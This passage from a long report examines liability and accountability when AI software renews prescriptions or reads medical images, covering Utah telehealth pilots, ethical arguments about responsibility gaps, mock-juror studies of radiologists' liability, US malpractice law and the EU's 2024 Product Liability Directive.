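Her chances could still depend on the company's terms of service. In May the Office found that Doctronic stated in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It now says its contracts forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

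The patient would also want to know why the software approved the renewal. Doctronic promised to log every decision point for review, which should help an auditor. But the agreement does not require it to give her the kind of medical record that other telehealth providers must keep. A state that can waive the record requirement could also require the company to give every patient a copy of her answers, the drug records it checked and the reason for the decision.

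Nolla's pilot improves on this in some respects. Its patients can message a licensed physician at any time, and the prescription record shows that AI wrote the prescription. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews, so someone outside the company will help determine whether the 95% figure is meaningful. But Holland & Knight reports that Nolla's agreement, like August AI's and Expect Fitness's, waives some professional conduct rules for certain affiliated clinicians.

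### The cases side by side

| | Evidence | Scope | Access to a clinician | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomized trial of over 105,000 women, with follow-up for interval cancers | Chooses one or two readers | A radiologist reads every image | Radiologist and screening program |
| IDx-DR | Trial with 819 people analysed, against a specialist standard | One disease in one group of patients | Specialist after a positive result | Maker, for labelled use; clinic, for referral |
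| Doctronic | Five months of reviews by the company's physicians | Renewals of nearly 190 drugs | Every case in Phase One; later, escalated cases or on request | Company; reviewing physician in Phase One |
| August AI | Newly authorized pilot | Renewals for stable adults | Every case at first | Company and reviewing clinicians |
| Nolla Health | Newly authorized pilot | New and repeat acne creams | Every case in Stage 1; later, escalated cases or on request | Company and reviewing physicians |

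The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, the case that removed the least human work. This is partly because MASAI had a clear outcome to measure and could use an existing national screening system, while Doctronic would have to find out what happened to patients with dozens of different conditions. It would be unreasonable to demand a trial of 100,000 people before letting software renew an allergy spray, but the possible harm from blood thinners is large enough to justify keeping a physician involved in every case until there is much better evidence.

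IDx-DR has the clearest accountability arrangement for a decision that no clinician reviews. Its maker restricted the product to one question, tested it against an independent standard and accepted liability for the answer. Utah could ask Doctronic and Nolla to make the same public commitment to accept liability before it lets either company issue prescriptions without clinician review. Both companies already say their software is safe enough for this, and they are better able to insure the remaining risk than patients are.

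## Who answers for a wrong decision: ethical arguments and liability

If Utah lets software renew prescriptions without prior review, a patient harmed by a wrong renewal may find that the physician named on the label did not make the decision. Several common arguments for preventing this by having a human decide support only the weaker conclusion that some person or institution should answer for the decision.

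### Blame without control

The best-known argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and starts from an ordinary idea about blame:

1. We may justly blame a person for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. When a machine learns, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
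3. So when such a machine causes harm and nobody was careless, we cannot justly blame anyone.

The conclusion that a human must decide also requires the premise that medicine should not allow serious harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias did not draw this conclusion. One of his examples is software that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, so some healthy people will receive a frightening diagnosis. He wrote that having a pathologist check every result would not solve this, because nobody would need the software if a pathologist were available. He also did not think statistics could settle responsibility, since knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not establish who is responsible when one fails. He thought society could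 not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and its laws.

The second premise fits much clinical software poorly. Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning while in use, but a model like the first Epic sepsis score stays the same until someone updates it. Its maker cannot foresee which individual patients it will get wrong, but can measure how often it is wrong and in which groups of patients, and can decide not to sell it. The designers of the lung software had control over whether to accept more false alarms, and they can be asked to defend their choice to do so.

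There are also familiar cases of harm in which nobody is to blame. Matthias describes a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society shares the cost. A careful doctor who misses a very rare disease is in much the same position.

Adding a doctor closes the gap only if she has the control that the first premise requires. If she cannot tell the software's wrong answers from its right ones, blaming her is as unjust as blaming the programmer. The argument therefore supports having a human decide where clinicians can catch the errors and, where they can't, holding someone responsible for the choice to sell or use the system.

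### Reasons from someone who can be questioned

A second argument concerns what the patient is owed:

1. A patient who must live with a serious decision is entitled to reasons that she can question.
2. Answering her properly includes considering new facts and changing the decision if they justify it.
3. Software cannot answer her in this way.
4. So a human must make the decision.

Language models have weakened the third premise, because a chatbot can respond to questions and revise its advice. But the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer, and it has no authority over the patient's care unless someone grants it. The last step is even weaker, because a doctor who had no part in the original decision can review, explain and reverse it, as happens in an appeal. To do this, she needs to know how the hospital used the software and have the time and authority to reopen the case before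 it is too late. That means before the operation in the case of an amputation, though a prompt second examination may be enough for a yearly eye test.

Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that hospitals can use opaque models accountably without explaining the models' reasoning. He separates accountability into responsibility, proper conduct and redress. A hospital can compensate a patient and show that it tested the software properly without knowing how the model reached its output. But a patient who was refused treatment may still want to know what would have changed the result, and she can't learn that from evidence that the model performs well on average.

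*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, an essay published by Becker's Hospital Review, takes a stricter view. It proposes that some clinical decisions remain under human authority however capable AI becomes, partly because medical trust depends on identifiable people whom patients can sue and licensing boards can discipline. This is a good reason to identify a responsible person before using the software, but a weaker reason to have that person make each decision, since patients can also sue a hospital or a company, and the law can hold a named person responsible for how they use the software.

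### The patient's own values

The best argument for a human decision concerns treatment more than diagnosis. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, uses the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which generated treatment recommendations for cancer patients. Her concern can be put this way:

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends partly on what she values, such as a longer life or fewer side effects.
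2. A system that ranks treatments has to give these things some relative weight.
3. If the weights are fixed and hidden, the system imposes values that the patient may not share.
4. So the patient should be able to choose according to her own values.

Suppose one cancer treatment gives a patient an average of 24 months with severe side effects and another gives 18 months without them. If she considers a month with side effects worth a fraction w of an ordinary month, the longer treatment is better for her when

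24 × w > 18,

or when w is above 0.75. A patient with a w of 0.9 would choose it, and a patient with a w of 0.6 would not. Software that ranks treatments by survival recommends it to both. Its forecasts could be perfect, and better ones would not help the second patient.

This argument does require a human to decide, but it gives the decision to the patient rather than the doctor. A doctor who assumes that everyone wants to live as long as possible makes the same mistake as the software. McDougall also sees an opportunity for AI, because a system could ask patients about their goals and adjust its recommendations. The doctor would then help the patient work out what she wants, which may be difficult for someone who has just learned that she has cancer.

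Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think opacity makes that conversation harder. In patient-centred medicine, the doctor and patient share information and deliberate together, but a doctor cannot share reasons she does not have. How serious this is depends on what is hidden. In the example above, the patient needs to know the survival times, the side effects and how certain they are, and she could choose without knowing how the model calculated them. She would have more reason to object if the model had only named a treatment.

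Values matter less when a doctor is determining whether a patient has a brain bleed than when the patient is deciding how much further testing to accept to rule one out.

### Why a required human may make things worse

Bjerring and Busch also present the opposing argument. A general practitioner who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading such scans. If software is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than that expert, then by the same reasoning the doctor must follow the software, all else being equal. They accept this duty and argue that it conflicts with patient-centred medicine, but they do not resolve the conflict.

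The duty is hard to dismiss given the number of patients harmed. Suppose doctors make 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients and software makes 50, but someone can be blamed only for the doctors' errors. A person who did not know whether she would be harmed would probably choose the software, especially if the hospital compensated everyone who was. Insisting on doctors would give every harmed patient someone to blame, but it would harm 50 more patients per 1,000.

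There are two good replies. The software's 50 errors might fall mostly on one group, whose members would then have reason to prefer the doctors. And if nobody has to answer for the errors, nobody may try to reduce them. But monitoring and liability address both problems more directly than a doctor's veto does.

Institutions already answer for many of the tools doctors use. A doctor who treats a patient for low potassium does not repeat the blood test, and if the analyser was badly calibrated, we expect the laboratory to answer for it. Hospitals could answer for prediction software in the same way, but checking it is expensive. I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that people at major hospital systems put the cost of properly vetting a complex new algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. At the higher figure,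 a hospital that used the algorithm for 5,000 patients in a year would pay $100 per patient, while a system with 200,000 patients would pay $2.50. Cohen wants hospitals to share more of this work, since small ones may otherwise go without useful software.

Ben Green, who works on technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to correct algorithms, though the evidence suggests that people generally can't do this reliably. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and shift responsibility to frontline staff. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.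 Green wrote about government, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that his first criticism also applies to medicine.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the shifting of responsibility after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who were used to automation, mishandled the plane. Public accounts focused more on their mistakes than on the system that had left them unprepared.

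Some doctors already expect to be held responsible. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist said that a colleague who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. That is fair if the colleague ignored obvious warning signs, but much less fair if the hospital ordered 40 scores to be approved in an hour or penalised disagreement, as patients allege UnitedHealth did with its 1% target.

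### Control without approving every case

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to keep humans responsible without putting one in front of every output. Their 2018 account of meaningful human control, written with autonomous weapons and other autonomous systems in mind, sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
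- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and recognises her own responsibility for its effects.

Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven all draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, but Matthias reaches a different conclusion from the other two. He asks whether anyone could control the particular action, whereas they also count control exercised through the design of the whole system and the organisation around it.

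The Pittsburgh neural network would probably have failed the tracking condition. The danger of treating asthma patients at home gave doctors a strong reason to admit them, but the model's scores did not respond to that reason. Requiring a doctor's signature would not have changed the scores. A hospital can also fail the tracing condition if only the engineers understand the model, only the doctors understand the clinic, and no one considers the combination their responsibility.

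A system could meet both conditions without anyone reviewing each case beforehand. The retinal test, which answers one narrow question, may be an example. The tracing condition requires a person with the right understanding. The maker's acceptance of liability does not by itself satisfy that condition, but it gives the company a strong reason to employ such a person.

Both conditions are matters of degree, which weakens this account. A hospital could appoint a director of AI safety and claim to have met the tracing condition. If it gave her no power to stop anything, she would be another crumple zone. The account helps only if she can obtain performance data, change the threshold and switch the software off.

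### One missed bleed

Legal liability depends on who did what. Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. A clot-dissolving drug may prevent brain damage if the cause is a clot, but it could make a brain bleed much worse. Software analyses her CT scan, and a radiologist makes the final reading. In the cases in the table, she has a brain bleed.

| | Radiologist follows the software | Radiologist overrides it |
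|---|---|---|
| Software is right and flags a bleed | Doctors withhold the drug. There is no injury from a misreading. | Doctors give the drug and harm her. She sues the radiologist, and the flag is evidence against him. |
| Software is wrong and reports no bleed | Doctors give the drug and harm her. She may sue the radiologist, the hospital or the maker. The radiologist can point out that the software missed the bleed too. | Doctors withhold the drug. There is no injury, and probably no one outside the hospital hears of the software's error. |

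Now suppose she is not bleeding and the software raises a false alarm. If the radiologist follows it, doctors may withhold a drug that would have helped her. She could sue, but she would have to discover that the alarm was false and prove that the drug would have prevented her disability. If he overrides it, she gets the right treatment and has no reason to sue.

Radiologists may override false alarms far more often than true ones. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that AI services flagged 12.65% of scans without a bleed, while radiologists wrongly reported a bleed in 0.17%. The radiologists missed 1.09% of the bleeds, all of which the AI had detected. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, the AI would raise about 114 false alarms, and the radiologists would dismiss at least 112 of them. They would also miss about one bleed that the AI had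 found, and that is the only one of these overrides a jury would hear about.

### What mock jurors thought

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge doctors' decisions to accept or reject AI advice. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults, of whom 1,356 passed comprehension and other checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large, and her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

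Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
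|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Larger dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' second figure as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

In the first and third rows, the doctor gave the same standard dose and the patient suffered the same harm. Yet in 2020, American participants rated the doctor 1.2 points lower if he had rejected AI advice to give the larger dose. Standard care therefore protected the doctor less when the AI had disagreed with it, though the gap had fallen to 0.4 points by 2023. In all four groups, a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest rating.

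When the AI recommended the larger dose, the 2020 study found that accepting the advice was slightly safer legally than rejecting it, but the later study found no meaningful difference in any group. These results weaken an older worry, described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that liability law would lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. But participants rated reasonableness without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury.

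Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked for something closer to a verdict. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version without AI or to one of four with it, which varied whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain bleed case, they sided with the patient at these rates:

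| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right, which would explain why the error rate helped the radiologist. This gives hospitals a reason to keep good local figures on their software's errors, since a radiologist may need them in court.

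In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then tested whether a radiologist's reading routine affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When he had read the scan once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. When he had also read it beforehand without AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did, a difference of 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33.

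A second reading can therefore make a doctor look more careful to a jury even when it changes nothing for the patient. It may also improve care, but the health workers in Nigeria, who likewise committed to a plan before seeing the AI's advice, were poor at telling good advice from bad.

### What these judgments encourage

If jurors behave like the participants, the legally safest course for radiologists is to report a possible bleed whenever they or the software suspect one. This would catch nearly every bleed, but at the error rates above it would also cause at least 114 false alarms among 900 patients without a bleed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests.

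The effect can be written as a change in the decision threshold. Let L be the extra weight a doctor gives a miss because he fears a lawsuit. He then acts on any risk above

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + L).

If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 19, the threshold for acting on a warning is a 5% risk. If the fear of being sued adds L = 30 to the weight of a miss, the threshold falls to 2%. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 3% risk after the radiologist has looked at both the scan and the warning. Acting on none of the warnings would cause 30 misses, or 570 units of harm. Acting on all of them would cause 970 false alarms, or 970 units. The fear of being sued would lead the radiologist to act on all of them, which would help 30 patients but make the group worse off.

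Liability is not always harmful in this way. If doctors dismiss good warnings too readily, as many did in the Kenyan trial, some fear of a lawsuit could improve their decisions. But L depends on what a jury will think of a disagreement with AI, not on whether this doctor's disagreements are usually right.

### American malpractice law in 2026

American malpractice law is mostly state law, and courts still judge doctors who use AI by the ordinary rules of negligence. A patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty, failed to meet the required standard of care, and injured her as a result. Courts traditionally defined that standard by what other doctors customarily do, but courts in some states instead ask what a reasonable doctor would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new restatement that relies less on custom.

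*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor may be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI assists, and that doctors could eventually be negligent for not using an accurate tool.

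Patients may also sue the hospital, either for its employees' negligence or for its own carelessness in choosing and maintaining equipment. Suing the maker is harder. Courts have not always treated software as a product, and a maker can argue that it adequately warned the doctor, whose job was to protect the patient. Federal law may also block the claim, depending on how the FDA reviewed the device. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that full approval of a high-risk device blocks many state claims about its safety, but in 1996 it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an existing one. Most AI devices reach the market through this kind of clearance.

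Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation, because the patient usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented her injury. Suppose an early diagnosis raises the chance of surviving a cancer from 30% to 60%. Among 100 patients whose cancer a doctor negligently missed, 70 die, and early diagnosis would have saved 30 of them. For any one of the 70, the chance that the mistake caused the death is 30/70, or about 43%. Under the usual rule, all 70 families could lose their cases, although the mistakes killed 30 people. Many states soften this result by allowing compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

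*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The claims alone do not establish that AI caused the harm.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union is making it easier to sue the maker. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. A maker is liable for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defect, even if it was not careless.

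The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if she shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

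A wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect. Software that finds 95% of brain bleeds, as its maker claims, will still miss 50 of every 1,000. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker may cite its statistical guarantee in defence and argue that the patient's bleed was one of the expected 50. The patient would have a stronger case if she could show that the software missed far more than 5% of bleeds in patients like her, or that the maker knew of a correctable fault. Disclosure also matters because it could give her this evidence.

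Under the directive, if a software defect and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. National law decides whether the maker can then recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital.

National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital used AI carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient with a strong claim against a maker may therefore find it harder to win a claim against the hospital that ignored the maker's instructions, and her chances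 will vary by country.

### What the doctors' associations want

The American Medical Association wants liability to fall on those best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under its policy, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for it. The association also holds that an employer should be liable if it requires doctors to use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks. The association has an interest in protecting its members, but its policy fits the principle that people should not be blamed for what they cannot control.

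The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, puts more emphasis on who decides. Its 2025 statement on AI in medical care calls for a physician to remain in the loop. The two positions are compatible when software advises a doctor who can judge the advice, but they are harder to reconcile for a retinal test in a clinic without an eye specialist. A doctor there who approved results without being able to read the images would be exposed to blame without giving the patient a second opinion.
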